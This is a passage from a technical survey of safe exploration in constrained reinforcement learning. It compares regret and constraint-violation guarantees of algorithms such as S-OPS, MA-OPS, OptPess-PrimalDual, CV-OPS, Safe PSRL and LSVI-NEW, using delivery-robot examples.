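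When the confidence radius has fallen to 0.1, the robot has enough data to show that the lane is safe and can take it on every trip, but it needs more to determine how much slack the lane leaves. The search ends when the radius is a third of ρ. The robot then has a baseline with a known margin of 0.067 and can take an untried route on about 12% of trips instead of 2%.

While the search continues, the gap between ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ is more than ρ/2. But the gaps come from estimation error, so over n exploratory episodes they add up to at most order √n. Therefore nρ/2 is at most of order √n, which makes n at most of order 1/ρ² and the sum of the gaps at most of order 1/ρ. Each exploratory episode requires e/d baseline episodes on average, and e is at most the gap, so the whole search takes on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes.

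Adding the regret of S-OPS with its new baseline gives

√K/ρ + 1/(dρ),

up to logarithms and factors that depend on H, S and A. The original margin now affects only a one-time cost that does not grow with K.

If we ignore constants and logarithms, then with d = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and a million episodes, the S-OPS bound is 1,000/0.01 = 100,000 and the MA-OPS bound is 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000. If the agent can lose at most 1 per episode, the S-OPS bound is informative only after 10,000 episodes, but the better baseline makes the MA-OPS bound informative after about 1,400.

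The bounds are less favourable once the other factors are included. For an environment with H = S = A = 2 and the same margins, the leading terms are about 2.3 million for S-OPS and 230,000 for MA-OPS. The one-time term, H⁵S³A/(dρ), is about 510,000. The total possible loss over a million episodes is 2 million, so the S-OPS bound guarantees nothing and the MA-OPS bound guarantees fairly little. If the original baseline is already the safest policy, as the footpath was in the two-leg example, MA-OPS gains nothing from the search.

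### Why the margins cannot drop out of the regret

Zuo and Stradi also proved that no algorithm with zero violation can have a better dependence on K, d and ρ. If an algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ, keeps every episode safe in all environments with margins d and ρ, then its regret is of order √K/ρ + 1/(dρ) with probability at least 3/4 − 2δ in some environment with one step, one constraint and three actions. This holds for ρ up to 1/8, δ up to 1/16 and K of at least 1/(dρ).

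The proof uses two pairs of environments. The agent cannot quickly tell the two environments in a pair apart, so it has to stay safe in both. In each case the cost limit is 0.5 and the footpath costs 0.5 − d.

In the pair of environments behind √K/ρ, a shortcut earns 1, while the footpath and the lane earn 0.5 each. The lane costs 0.5 − ρ. The shortcut costs 0.5 in one environment and 0.5 + ε in the other, with ε = 1/(8√K). For a million episodes, ε is 0.000125, which is too small to detect reliably within the run, so the agent has to behave as if the shortcut were slightly over the limit. To offset the possible excess, it must give the other routes a total probability of at least ε/(ρ + ε), even if all of that probability goes to the lane.

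With ρ = 0.1, this probability is about 0.12%. If the shortcut is safe, the agent needlessly loses 0.5 on each of these trips, or about 620 over a million episodes. A larger ρ makes the lane more effective at offsetting the excess, so the agent needs it less often. The term does not include d because this calculation does not use the original baseline.

The pair behind 1/(dρ) has two routes that earn 1, while the footpath earns nothing. One of the two costs 0.5 − ρ and the other 0.5 + 2ρ, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the costs are 0.4 and 0.7. A policy that is safe either way can give the two routes a total probability of at most

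2d/(ρ + 2d),

which is one in six here. The agent needs on the order of 1/ρ² observations of these routes to tell them apart, and it gets one only about every ρ/(2d) episodes when d is small. It therefore spends on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes mostly on the footpath, earning nothing.

Rewards are fixed in all four environments, so the lower bound holds even without an adversary. It also applies to OptPess-LP, DOPE and every other algorithm with zero violation. It matches the upper bound in K, d and ρ, but not in H, S and A, and the proven constants are very small. For the pair with swapped costs, the proof gives a regret of at least 1/(1152dρ), which is less than 1 in the example.

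### How this compares with earlier lower bounds

For bandits, Pacchiano and colleagues had shown in their 2024 paper that no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than

max(√(AK), (1 − r0)/d²),

where r0 is the baseline's reward. In their construction, one action is either the best safe choice or over the limit by 2d, and telling these cases apart takes on the order of 1/d² trials. They drew a stark conclusion for very small margins. If d is of order 1/√K and the baseline earns at most half of the maximum reward, regret has to grow in proportion to K, so the agent cannot learn in any useful sense.

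The 1/d² lower bound is compatible with MA-OPS because no policy in Pacchiano and colleagues' environments has more slack than the baseline. There d equals ρ, and a search for a better baseline would find nothing. The MA-OPS bound can fall below 1/d² when ρ is larger than d. With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, it is 2,000 after 10,000 episodes, while 1/d² is 10,000. When d = ρ, the newer lower bound of √K/d is at least as large as 1/d² once K reaches 1/d², and it shows that OPB's regret of √(AK)/d has the best possible dependence on K and d.

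Stradi and colleagues proved that an agent cannot avoid the factor 1/ρ by breaking the limit only occasionally. Their lower bound of order √K/ρ covers every algorithm whose positive violation grows more slowly than √K, including CV-OPS, which starts without a known safe policy and keeps its total violation constant. Their SV-OPS algorithm, which runs the planned policy without the protective coin toss, has a regret bound that does not depend on the margin, but its positive violation can grow like √K.

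The margin is only part of the price, because the baseline's reward matters too. Genalti, Stradi and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs*, studied bandits with arbitrarily changing losses and a known baseline of maximum margin, so that d = ρ. They proved a lower bound of order

(Δ/ρ)√K + √(ωK).

Here Δ is the root-mean-square difference in loss per round between the baseline and the best safe policy, and ω is an upper bound on the best safe policy's average loss. The factor 1/ρ multiplies only Δ, so the safety requirement adds little to the total when the baseline performs almost as well as the best safe policy. With a million rounds, ρ = 0.1 and ω = 0.25, the formula gives 5,000 + 500 if Δ is 0.5, but only 200 + 500 if Δ is 0.02.

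Their SOLB algorithm, which uses the same kind of mixing as S-OPS, matches this dependence on Δ and ω. Its upper bound has an extra factor of 1/ρ on the second term, but Genalti and colleagues conjecture that this factor is unnecessary.

These results point to a weakness in MA-OPS, which chooses its new baseline by slack alone. A do-nothing policy often has a large margin but earns almost no reward. Suppose the footpath earns 0.95 with a margin of 0.01, and the lane earns 0.2 with a margin of 0.1. The ratio (1 − r0)/d from Pacchiano and colleagues' upper bound is 5 for the footpath and 8 for the lane, so the robot might do better to keep the footpath. If rewards are stable, a search that weighs slack against reward would make more sense. Choosing by slack alone is defensible when rewards can change arbitrarily, because a baseline that has earned well so far may earn nothing later.

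### Exploring before the reward is known

In reward-free exploration, the agent first gathers data without any reward, then receives a reward function and plans from those data. This is useful when designers have many goals or expect to adjust the reward. In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) added a safety limit to both phases.

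Exploration must achieve anytime satisfaction, and the policy that the agent returns after planning must be strictly feasible, with a reward within ε of the best safe policy's. The planning phase can have a new limit. For example, the robot might explore under a limit on hard stops and later plan fast deliveries under a limit on battery use.

Huang and colleagues assume that the agent has a baseline with a known margin and that, for every limit it might face, some policy stays below that limit by at least a fixed amount. They also give the agent the cost function, so it only has to learn the transitions. They scale rewards and costs so that neither can total more than 1 per episode.

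Their method, SWEET, computes an uncertainty U(π) for each policy π. This is an upper bound on how wrong the estimated model can be about the expected total of any reward or cost function under π. Exploration then works as follows:

1. If the baseline's estimated cost plus its uncertainty is too close to the limit, choose the baseline.
2. Otherwise, consider all policies whose estimated cost plus uncertainty is below the limit by a small buffer, and choose the one with the highest uncertainty.
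3. Run the chosen policy with occasional random actions. The buffer covers the extra cost that these can cause.
4. Update the model, and stop once the baseline passes the first test and no allowed policy has an uncertainty above a set threshold.

In the planning phase, SWEET finds the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost plus uncertainty is within the new limit.

The safety limit could leave gaps in the data, because the agent can't freely run policies that might be unsafe. Mixing with the baseline solves this problem too, provided that the uncertainty of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the uncertainties of its parts. Huang and colleagues designed a way of capping estimated values so that U has this property. Suppose the agent may run a risky policy with probability 0.2 and the baseline otherwise. If no allowed policy has an uncertainty above 0.01, the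 risky policy's uncertainty can be at most 0.01/0.2 = 0.05.

They report that the number of exploratory episodes needed matches or improves on the best earlier results for exploration without a safety limit, up to constant factors. This holds for environments with a finite number of states and low-rank environments, where a few features determine the transitions even when there are very many states.

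Safety adds almost nothing to the number of episodes that reward-free exploration needs, even though it multiplies regret by 1/ρ. One reason is that regret measures lost reward, and a cautious episode earns less than the best safe policy. Reward-free exploration is measured in episodes, so a cautious episode counts the same as any other.

The margins also have to be among the "constant factors". In the pair of environments with swapped costs, the agent can't return a good safe policy until it knows which route is safe. (The example also works with a known cost function, if the route affects the probability of reaching a costly place.) Finding out takes on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes under the safety limit and 1/ρ² without it. With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, that is 1,000 episodes with the limit and 100 without it. This difference does not depend on ε, while the number of episodes needed for an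 accurate model grows like 1/ε². For ε = 0.01 that number is 10,000, so the extra 900 episodes matter little, and they matter less as the required accuracy increases.

Strict feasibility requires more data, since the lower bound by Vaswani and colleagues contains a factor of 1/ρ² even for unrestricted exploration. The regret bounds give the same factor, since a regret of √K/ρ averages 1/(ρ√K) per episode, which falls to ε after 1/(ρ²ε²) episodes. With ρ = 0.1, the factor is 100. Safe exploration therefore requires almost no extra data only when the margins stay fixed and the comparison leaves out the additional data needed for strict feasibility.

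## Learning when no safe policy is known

The zero-violation algorithms described so far all start from a baseline policy. This requirement is unavoidable because, without prior knowledge, no algorithm can guarantee that even its first episode is safe.

### Why the first episode needs prior knowledge

Suppose the delivery robot moves to a new campus, where it chooses a north or south route for each trip. The limit is 0.5 hard stops per trip. One route has an expected cost of 0.4 and the other 0.8, but nobody knows which is which. The robot has no data before its first trip, so it takes the north route with the same probability p in both possible environments.

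- If the north route is the quiet one, the expected cost is 0.8 − 0.4p, which is within the limit only if p is at least 0.75.
- If the south route is the quiet one, the expected cost is 0.4 + 0.4p, which is within the limit only if p is at most 0.25.

No value of p meets both conditions. Choosing p at random does not help, because every value is unsafe in at least one of the two environments. In one of them, the first trip therefore breaks the limit with probability at least one half, so the algorithm cannot guarantee staying within the limit with 95% probability.

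The operator must be able to name a policy that is safe in every environment that might be the real one. Knowing that a safe policy exists, or what it costs, doesn't help, because the safest policy costs 0.4 and the Slater margin ρ is 0.1 in both environments. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, assume the operator's requirement is met by giving the learner an initial set of actions that are safe under every constraint function it considers possible.

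A safe policy without slack makes the first episode safe but leaves the agent unable to learn. Suppose the robot also has a footpath that costs exactly the limit of 0.5, and a new route that earns more and costs either 0.4 or 0.6. If the new route costs 0.6, giving it any positive probability breaks the limit, so an algorithm with anytime satisfaction may do this with probability at most δ over the whole run. The robot's data are the same in both cases until it gives the new route some probability. It therefore also ignores the route with probability at least 1 − δ when the route costs 0.4, and its regret grows in proportion to K.

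In *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making*, Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) proved that requiring safety in every round forces linear regret in general. They study problems in which an agent and a random environment take turns moving down a tree, as in a card game. Stradi and colleagues point out that the result already holds for simple bandits. In the slides for their paper, Bernasconi and colleagues add that regret stays linear if the only strategy the agent knows lies exactly on the limit.

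When every action must be safe, even a safe set with slack may not be enough for low regret. Sridharan and Yoo define a measure of the conflict between earning reward now and learning about the constraint from safe actions. They prove that if this measure stays large on average, no safe algorithm can drive average regret to zero. With linear constraints, safe actions give enough information about the other actions, and their algorithm achieves regret of order √K.

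### What the operator has to know

To satisfy the constraint at all times with low regret, the agent therefore needs a policy it can run and an assurance that the policy's cost is below τ. The algorithms also use this cost, c0, or an upper bound on it, to decide how much the agent may explore.

Liu and colleagues show how the agent can find such a bound itself if the operator knows only that the baseline policy has some slack. As in the bandit problem, the agent first runs only the baseline, until τ − ĉ is at least 3r, where ĉ is the average cost so far and r is its confidence radius. It then uses ĉ + r in place of c0. With high probability this value is at least c0 and at most halfway between c0 and τ, so the agent keeps at least half of the true margin and the leading term of the regret bound at most doubles.

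The radius in their appendix is too small, however. It is the right size for the average cost per step under independent noise, whereas c0 is the total cost of an episode. For costs between 0 and 1, a valid radius after k runs is

r = H √(log(2K/δ) / (2k)),

and the agent then stops after about 8H² log(2K/δ)/d² runs at most. For the two-leg robot with its limit of 0.6, that is about 2,600 trips in a run of 10,000, compared with about 650 under the published formula. The method itself still works with the larger radius.

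### Where a baseline can come from

Stradi and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. A delivery robot can wait in its depot, and a recommender system can show nothing. This argument doesn't work where inaction is risky. A car can't safely stop on a motorway, and an untreated patient may get worse.

An existing controller is another source, since its operator may have records of its cost. Suppose past footpath trips averaged 0.2 hard stops each. The table shows what the operator can conclude with 95% confidence from different numbers of trips.

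| Recorded trips | Upper bound on the cost | Usable margin under a limit of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75 | none |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The records have to describe the same policy under the same conditions. If staff drove the robot by hand on busy days and left those trips out, the average is too low.

An operator can also use records of several policies to find a baseline that nobody has run before. The safety inequality behind OptPess-LP holds for all policies at once, so the operator can compute pessimistic costs from past data and pick any policy whose pessimistic cost is below τ. This works only for policies that keep to states and actions that the records cover well, because the penalties are too large elsewhere.

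In simulations, researchers can often compute a safe baseline policy because they know the true environment. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2023) computed the baseline it needed to test DOPE by solving the true environment with a tighter limit. An operator who knew the true environment could solve for the optimal policy directly and would not need to learn it.

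### What happens if the baseline's cost is wrong

An overestimate of c0 is safe and only slows learning. The effect of an underestimate depends on how the algorithm uses the number.

In the single-choice trips with a limit of 0.5, suppose the operator states a footpath cost of 0.2 when the true cost is 0.4. If a new route costs 0.8 and the robot knows this, the mixing rule allows the route on half of all trips. The planned cost is 0.5, but the true cost is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. In general, the true cost can exceed the limit by as much as the error in c0 times the probability of running the baseline.

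This excess can last forever in OPB, because the algorithm keeps using the stated cost even after thousands of footpath trips have shown it to be wrong. The excess fades in S-OPS, because the agent runs the baseline less often as its estimates improve.

OptPess-LP estimates the baseline's cost from data, so the same mistake affects reward instead of safety. With a limit of 0.6 and a stated cost of 0.2, the two-leg robot leaves the baseline only when the pessimistic estimate of the baseline's cost falls below 0.4. If the true cost is 0.45, the estimate will almost certainly never fall that low, and the robot will stay on a safe but mediocre policy.

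The worst case is a baseline that itself exceeds the limit. If the footpath policy's true cost is 0.7, OptPess-LP runs it and breaks the limit on every trip. The problem would show up in the data, but the algorithm has no other policy to fall back on. An operator should therefore monitor the baseline's average cost rather than rely on the original assessment.

### OptPess-PrimalDual: a tighter limit instead of a baseline

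On the campus with two unfamiliar routes, the robot can tell them apart after a few dozen trips on each, so the violation it can't avoid while learning doesn't have to grow with the number of episodes K. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, aims for a violation bounded by a constant. The agent doesn't know a safe policy, but it knows a cost c0 < τ that some policy achieves.

Unlike OptPess-LP, the algorithm lowers its cost estimates. Its caution comes from a tightening term εₖ that reduces the limit in episode k to τ − εₖ. Leaving out constants and logarithms, εₖ is H²√(S³A/k), so the limit is tightest at the start. Each episode has four steps:

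1. Raise every reward estimate and lower every cost estimate by (1 + SH)β.
2. Set the price of cost to λₖ/ηₖ, where λₖ is the multiplier and ηₖ = dH√k.
3. Find the policy with the highest estimated reward minus priced cost, using ordinary backward planning, and run it.
4. Update the multiplier by λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + Ĉₖ(πₖ) + εₖ − τ), where Ĉₖ(πₖ) is the policy's lowered cost estimate.

Early on, εₖ can be so large that no policy meets the tightened limit. For the two-leg robot, it starts at about 261 hard stops, though a trip can have at most two. A linear program would then have no solution, but a planner that penalizes cost using a multiplier always returns some policy. The multiplier rises quickly during these episodes, which increases the penalty on cost in later ones.

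The final multiplier limits net violation in the same way as for OptDual-CMDP, except that the tightening terms are now subtracted:

net violation ≤ Σ [C(πₖ) − Ĉₖ(πₖ)] + λ_(K+1) − Σ εₖ.

Let X be H²√(S³AK) times the square root of a logarithm. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimation errors in the first sum total at most about 8X. The final multiplier is at most of order H²√K, because a large multiplier leads the planner to favour policies with slack, which reduce it. The tightening terms total about 10X, enough to cancel both the errors and the final multiplier, leaving only a constant from the early episodes. Regret is of the same order as for OptPess-LP.

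The constant is large. It is roughly the largest possible excess per episode, H − τ, multiplied by the number of episodes until εₖ falls to d/2. For the robot, that number is about 4 million trips. In any shorter run, the guarantee does not rule out the maximum violation on every trip.

The bound also covers only net violation, so it does not limit how many episodes are unsafe. The robot must have many unsafe episodes because backward planning makes it switch between safe and unsafe routes, as with OptDual-CMDP. The safe route earns 0.8 and the best unsafe route earns 2.0, so the robot has to exceed the limit on at least 40% of trips in the long run to approach the best safe reward of 1.28.

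### CV-OPS: learn a baseline, then stay safe

The CV-OPS algorithm by Stradi and colleagues avoids this cancellation. The agent first searches for a baseline, then uses it to run S-OPS, which keeps every later episode safe with high probability. MA-OPS also searches during learning, but it starts from a known baseline, looks for a better one, and never has to break the limit.

The search ignores rewards and combines two learning algorithms. One chooses policies to reduce a weighted sum of the constraint costs. The other shifts the weights towards whichever constraint the agent violates most. With a single constraint, only the choice of policy matters.

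After each episode, the agent adds up the slack it has observed so far. It stops once the total exceeds a threshold that allows for learning error and chance. This threshold grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of episodes. Since some policy has slack ρ, the total eventually grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so it must pass the threshold.

The new baseline is the mixture of all policies from the search. Its stated margin is the average observed slack minus an allowance for chance. With high probability, the stated margin is at least ρ/2 and no more than the mixture's true margin. The agent has to draw a new policy from the mixture for each episode.

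Stradi and colleagues prove that the search takes at most order 1/ρ⁴ episodes. All unsafe episodes occur during the search, so their number and the positive violation are also at most order 1/ρ⁴. The agent doesn't need to know ρ, c0 or any policy in advance.

This guarantee is much stronger than a constant net violation, but the constants are again large. Part of the bound on the search length is (10H log(1/δ)/ρ)⁴, which is about 500 million trips for the two-leg robot. Stradi and colleagues note that the fourth power would become a square if the policy learner's regret bound had no logarithmic factor, which would reduce this term to about 22,000. Even with the logarithm, the stopping rule needs only order 1/ρ² episodes up to logarithmic factors, so the search is probably much shorter than the proven bound.

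CV-OPS also doesn't limit the size of any single violation during the search, so the agent may have to try the worst route on campus to find out that it is the worst.

### Safe PSRL: plan with a sampled model

Kalagarla and colleagues replaced optimism with posterior sampling. Their algorithm, Safe PSRL, starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible model of the transition probabilities, and updates it with every observation. Before each episode, it draws one model from this distribution and plans as if that model were true. The sampled models vary more when the agent is more uncertain, so it explores without an exploration bonus.

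The analysis assumes that rewards and costs are known. The method otherwise resembles OptPess-PrimalDual, with the same kind of multiplier and a tightening term that shrinks like 1/√k. Its regret bound is H^2.5 · S√(AK)/d, which is smaller than OptPess-PrimalDual's by a factor of √(HS), and its net violation is bounded by a constant.

Both bounds are averages over environments drawn from the prior and over the agent's random draws, so violation can still be high in a particular environment if it is unlikely under the prior. Safe PSRL also needs c0 as an input, and every model in the prior's support must have a policy with cost at most c0.

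Kalagarla and colleagues tested Safe PSRL on a simulated wireless base station that streams media to a device. At each of the ten steps in an episode, the station chooses a fast or a slow service. It tries to keep the device's buffer from running empty while using the fast service at most five times per episode on average. Over 400,000 episodes, Safe PSRL had far lower regret than DOPE, whose regret grew almost linearly for much of the run because it kept relying on its baseline. A few of Safe PSRL's first policies broke the limit because the multiplier starts at zero and takes time to rise.

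The comparison provides little evidence about the proven guarantee, because Kalagarla and colleagues multiplied the tightening term by 0.05 to avoid excessive caution. They also conclude from a negative cumulative violation that almost all episodes were safe, which doesn't follow, because safe episodes can offset unsafe ones in a net total.

### When the agent has to estimate the limit too

In all these algorithms, the operator supplies the limit τ. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) also drops this assumption. Its examples are a car entering a country with unfamiliar traffic laws and a clinical trial of a drug whose safe dose is unknown. At each step, the agent observes a noisy sample of the limit along with the reward and the cost.

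The SPOT algorithm averages the samples from the most recent episodes, using a fixed fraction of all episodes so far. If the fraction is one half, it uses the last 500 episodes after 1,000 and the last 5,000 after 10,000. The average becomes more accurate over time while old samples drop out.

SPOT then plans with either the lower or the upper end of the confidence interval around the limit. If the robot's estimate is 0.6 ± 0.1, the pessimistic version plans with a limit of 0.5 and the optimistic version with 0.7. Zuo and He also suggest blending the two, but they prove bounds only for the fully pessimistic and fully optimistic versions.

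Both versions have regret and net violation of order √K. SPOT still underestimates costs, so pessimism about the limit does not reduce the violation to zero or a constant. For example, a policy with an estimated cost of 0.5 meets the pessimistic limit, but if the estimate is 0.3 too low, its true cost is 0.8. Satisfying the constraint throughout learning would also require raising the cost estimates and having a baseline policy that is safe under every plausible limit.

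Zuo and He conclude that pessimistic limits reduce both violation and reward. This is plausible, but their bounds support only the claim about reward. The regret bound is larger for the pessimistic version, by a factor of up to about √(SA) in one of its terms. For a single constraint, however, the two versions' violation bounds depend on K, H, S and A in the same way.

### How much a known policy gives away

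Kalagarla and colleagues call it unsatisfactory to assume that a safe policy is known. One could object more strongly that this assumes away the hard part of the problem, since it seems odd to start with a safe agent if safety is what the agent has to learn.

The example with two routes answers part of this objection, since anytime satisfaction is impossible without some such knowledge. Work that weakens the assumption also weakens the guarantee:

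| Algorithm | What the operator supplies | Guarantee on violation |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | a baseline and an upper bound on its cost | zero in every episode |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | a cost c0 that some policy achieves | constant net violation |
| Safe PSRL | c0 and a prior over transitions | constant net violation on average over the prior |
| CV-OPS | the assurance that some policy has slack | constant positive violation |

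The pattern also appears outside tabular CMDPs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) does not rely on safe actions or other guidance and assumes only that the cost functions belong to a certain mathematical class, but it aims to keep violation small, not to eliminate it. In Bayesian optimisation, where an algorithm tunes a system by testing one setting at a time, *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) notes that strict safety requires strong assumptions about the constraint. Its method lets the user choose the tolerated rate of violations, which must be above zero.

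An operator rarely has reason to supply c0 without a policy. Operators usually know that some policy has a cost of 0.2 because somebody has run one, so an operator who can justify c0 can usually supply the policy too. An exception is when a competitor publishes its accident rate but not its software. If the operator can't justify c0, CV-OPS is usually the better choice.

The objection to assuming a known safe policy is stronger in practice. The work needed to find such a policy varies between applications. For a delivery robot that can wait in its depot, a safe policy is easy to find, and the difficulty is earning more reward without exceeding the cost limit. An aircraft in flight has no harmless default action. Its engineers may spend years building a controller that stays within the limits, and a learning algorithm that starts from this controller only improves on their work.

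## Constraints on single steps and single runs

An agent that starts from a safe policy and never breaks an expected-cost limit can still have very harmful episodes, because the limit applies to an average over the possible outcomes of an episode. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. One policy costs exactly 1 in every episode. Another costs 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Both have an expected cost of 1, so under a limit of τ = 1 an agent with anytime satisfaction may run either policy from the first episode.

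The limit does restrict how often bad episodes occur. Costs are never negative, so the share of episodes with a cost of x or more is at most τ/x. With τ = 1, at most one episode in ten can have a cost of 10 or more, and at most one in a hundred can have a cost of 100 or more. Lowering τ makes such episodes rarer, but only a limit of zero rules them out. But with τ = 0, no policy can have an expected cost below the limit, so the baseline margin d is zero and algorithms that explore by mixing with a baseline can't learn.

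### Three stricter limits

Researchers have studied three kinds of constraint that leave less to the average:

- A limit on each step: the mean cost cₕ(s,a) is at most τ for every state and action that occurs in an episode.
- A ban on unsafe states or actions: the agent has zero probability of reaching any of them.
- A limit on the running total: c₁ + … + cₜ ≤ τ at every step t of every episode, with probability 1.

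*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) calls the limit on the running total an "anytime constraint", meaning one that applies at every moment of an episode. Anytime satisfaction instead means that a constraint holds in every episode of training, though that constraint may limit only an average.

The table applies three limits to four policies, each with 100 steps and an expected total cost of 1.

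| Policy | Expected total at most 1 | Mean cost at most 0.01 on each step | Running total at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 0.01 on every step | met | met | met |
| Costs 1 on the last step and 0 before | met | broken | met |
| Costs 1 with probability 0.01 on each step, otherwise 0 | met | met | broken |
| Costs 0 in 99 episodes and 100 in the hundredth | met | broken | broken |

Even with a step limit, an episode can have a high cost by chance. About 26% of the third policy's episodes cost 2 or more. Whether this matters depends on where the randomness comes from. If the cost is a physical quantity such as a motor's temperature and only the sensor is noisy, limiting the mean limits the real temperature. If the cost is a hard stop, the same limit only keeps the probability of a stop low.

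### Keeping track of the running total

Suppose the delivery robot's battery holds 3 units. The first leg uses 1 unit, or 2 if the robot has to take a detour, which happens on 10% of trips. On the second leg the robot can drive fast, which uses 2 units, or slowly, which uses 1. If it ignores its battery level, it has to drive slowly on every trip to be sure the battery lasts. If it checks the level, it can drive fast whenever there was no detour. It then drives fast on 90% of trips and uses exactly 3 units on every trip.

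A policy that only has to keep expected use at 3 units could also drive fast on 90% of trips, chosen at random. It would earn the same reward, but the robot would run flat on 9% of trips. To prevent this by lowering the limit on expected use, the operator would have to set it at 2.1 units, and the robot would never drive fast. McMahan and Zhu proved that the best policy under an expected-cost limit can exceed a running-total limit by any amount, and that tightening the expected limit can make the loss of reward arbitrarily large.

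Their solution adds the running total of cost to the state. Planning starts from the first state with a total of zero. For each combination of state and total, the planner keeps only the actions that cannot push the total over the limit, then does the same for the combinations those actions can lead to. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process without a constraint. Its best policy needs no randomness, because every action that a safe policy might draw must stay within the limit, so the agent can always take the best of them.

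The drawback is that the number of possible totals can become very large. If the robot can accept or skip a cost at each step, and the cost starts at 1 and doubles every step, there are more than a billion possible totals after 30 steps. McMahan and Zhu proved that the general problem is NP-hard, because it includes as a special case the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. With two or more constraints, even finding a safe policy is NP-hard.

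Coarser costs make planning manageable. If every cost is a whole number of units, a battery of 100 units allows at most 101 totals. For finer costs, McMahan and Zhu round the totals slightly down. This is optimism about cost, and the resulting policy earns at least the best safe reward but can exceed the limit by a small chosen amount. Their method is efficient as long as no single cost is extremely large. They also give a version that never exceeds the limit but has a weaker guarantee on reward.

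An agent can learn in the enlarged environment with any standard algorithm, but it has to know in advance which costs each action could have. Data can't replace this knowledge. If a detour happens on one trip in 1,000, the robot has a 37% chance of seeing none in its first 1,000 trips. A confidence interval can show that an event is rare but not that it is impossible, and a limit that must hold with probability 1 has to hold even when rare events happen.

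The agent can also get stuck if an action stays within the limit now but uses so much of the allowance that every later action might exceed it. This can't happen if an action with no cost is always available, but many environments have no such action.

### Certifying an action before taking it

When the limit applies to every chosen action, the agent can't explore by mixing in an unfamiliar action with a small probability. It must first check that each action's raised cost estimate is at most τ. Optimism about reward only helps it choose among the actions that pass this check.

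*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) extends this approach from the one-step choices of Safe-LUCB to many steps with unknown transitions. Its algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, describes each state-action pair by p features and assumes that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in them. In every state, the agent knows one safe action and its cost. Before each episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last step, certifies actions as safe in each state and adds a bonus to its estimates of their future rewards. During the episode, the agent takes the certified action with the highest estimate at each step.

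SLUCB-QVI enlarges the reward bonus for the same reason as OPB, but by a factor of 1 + 2H/d instead of 1 + 2/d, where d is the slack that the known safe action leaves in that state. The factor H appears because a choice can affect the rewards of all later steps. With high probability the agent never breaks the limit, and its regret is of order p^1.5 · H³√K/d, where d is now the smallest such slack.

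As with LC-LUCB, every blend between an action and the known safe one must be available. Amani and colleagues also give a randomised version, RSLUCB-QVI, that needs no blends. It draws each action from a probability distribution, and the mean cost under that distribution must be at most τ in every state the agent reaches. This constraint allows single actions above the limit, but a low cost at one step still can't offset a high cost at the next. The regret is of the same order.

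An agent that doesn't know the cost of the safe action can estimate it by repeating the action, as in the bandit problem. But Amani and colleagues require a separate set of trials for each state at each step, and an agent that rarely visits some states may never complete them. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) allows non-convex sets of features, but also assumes a known safe action in every state.

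### Avoiding states without a safe way out

If every state has a safe action, the agent can check each step separately. But real environments often have states where it is too late to act safely, as when a car approaches a bend too fast to brake in time.

In the courtyard gate example, the courtyard leg has an expected 0.2 hard stops, and the next leg has 0.1 if it starts from the square and 0.9 if it starts from the market. Suppose the limit is 0.5 on each leg and the caretaker locks the gate on 1% of trips. The courtyard leg is within the limit, but it sometimes leads to the market, where the robot has no safe option. A policy that must never break the limit therefore can't use the courtyard. If the limit applied to the expected total instead, the route would be acceptable, because it averages about 0.31 hard stops.

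Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, solved this problem with an algorithm called LSVI-NEW. It certifies states and actions backwards from the end of the episode. An action passes at step h only if

1. its raised cost estimate is within the limit for every possible next state, and
2. every possible next state has at least one certified action at step h + 1, or meets the limit itself if it is the last state.

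The second condition covers the rest of the episode because the agent has already applied the same test to the next step, so if the market fails the test, the courtyard does too.

The test requires the agent to know which next states are possible, though not how likely they are. Shi and colleagues give two reasons. If the agent wrongly believes that an action might lead to an unsafe state, it never tries the action, and if that action is the best one, the agent's regret grows in proportion to K. If the agent overlooks an unsafe state, it will eventually end up there.

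LSVI-NEW also needs a known set of safe paths with known costs, covering every state that the corresponding policy can reach. This set replaces the baseline policy. Shi and colleagues further assume that small changes to a safe action cause only small changes in rewards and later transitions. Otherwise, an agent could certify an action as safe that is very close to the best one and still lose a lot of reward.

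The reward bonus also becomes more complicated, because an agent may know that an action is safe at the first step but be unable to take it until it has certified the states that follow. LSVI-NEW adds bonuses for uncertain transitions at the current step, for uncertain costs later in the episode, and for uncertainty about the first step, which determines where the agent can go afterwards. Its regret is of the same order as SLUCB-QVI's, but the slack in the denominator is smaller because Shi and colleagues subtract an allowance for how much the cost could differ between the possible next states of one action. If those differences are large, the allowance can use up the slack, and the bound no longer applies.

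They also proved that no safe algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than the larger of pH√K and H/d², where d is the reduced slack.

### Allowing a bounded amount of violation

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, drop the assumptions of known safe actions and known next states. They assume only that some policy avoids all unsafe states. Zero violation is then unattainable, so they bound the total positive violation. This is the sum of max(0, c(s) − τ) over all the states the agent visits, where c(s) is the mean cost of state s and τ is the threshold.
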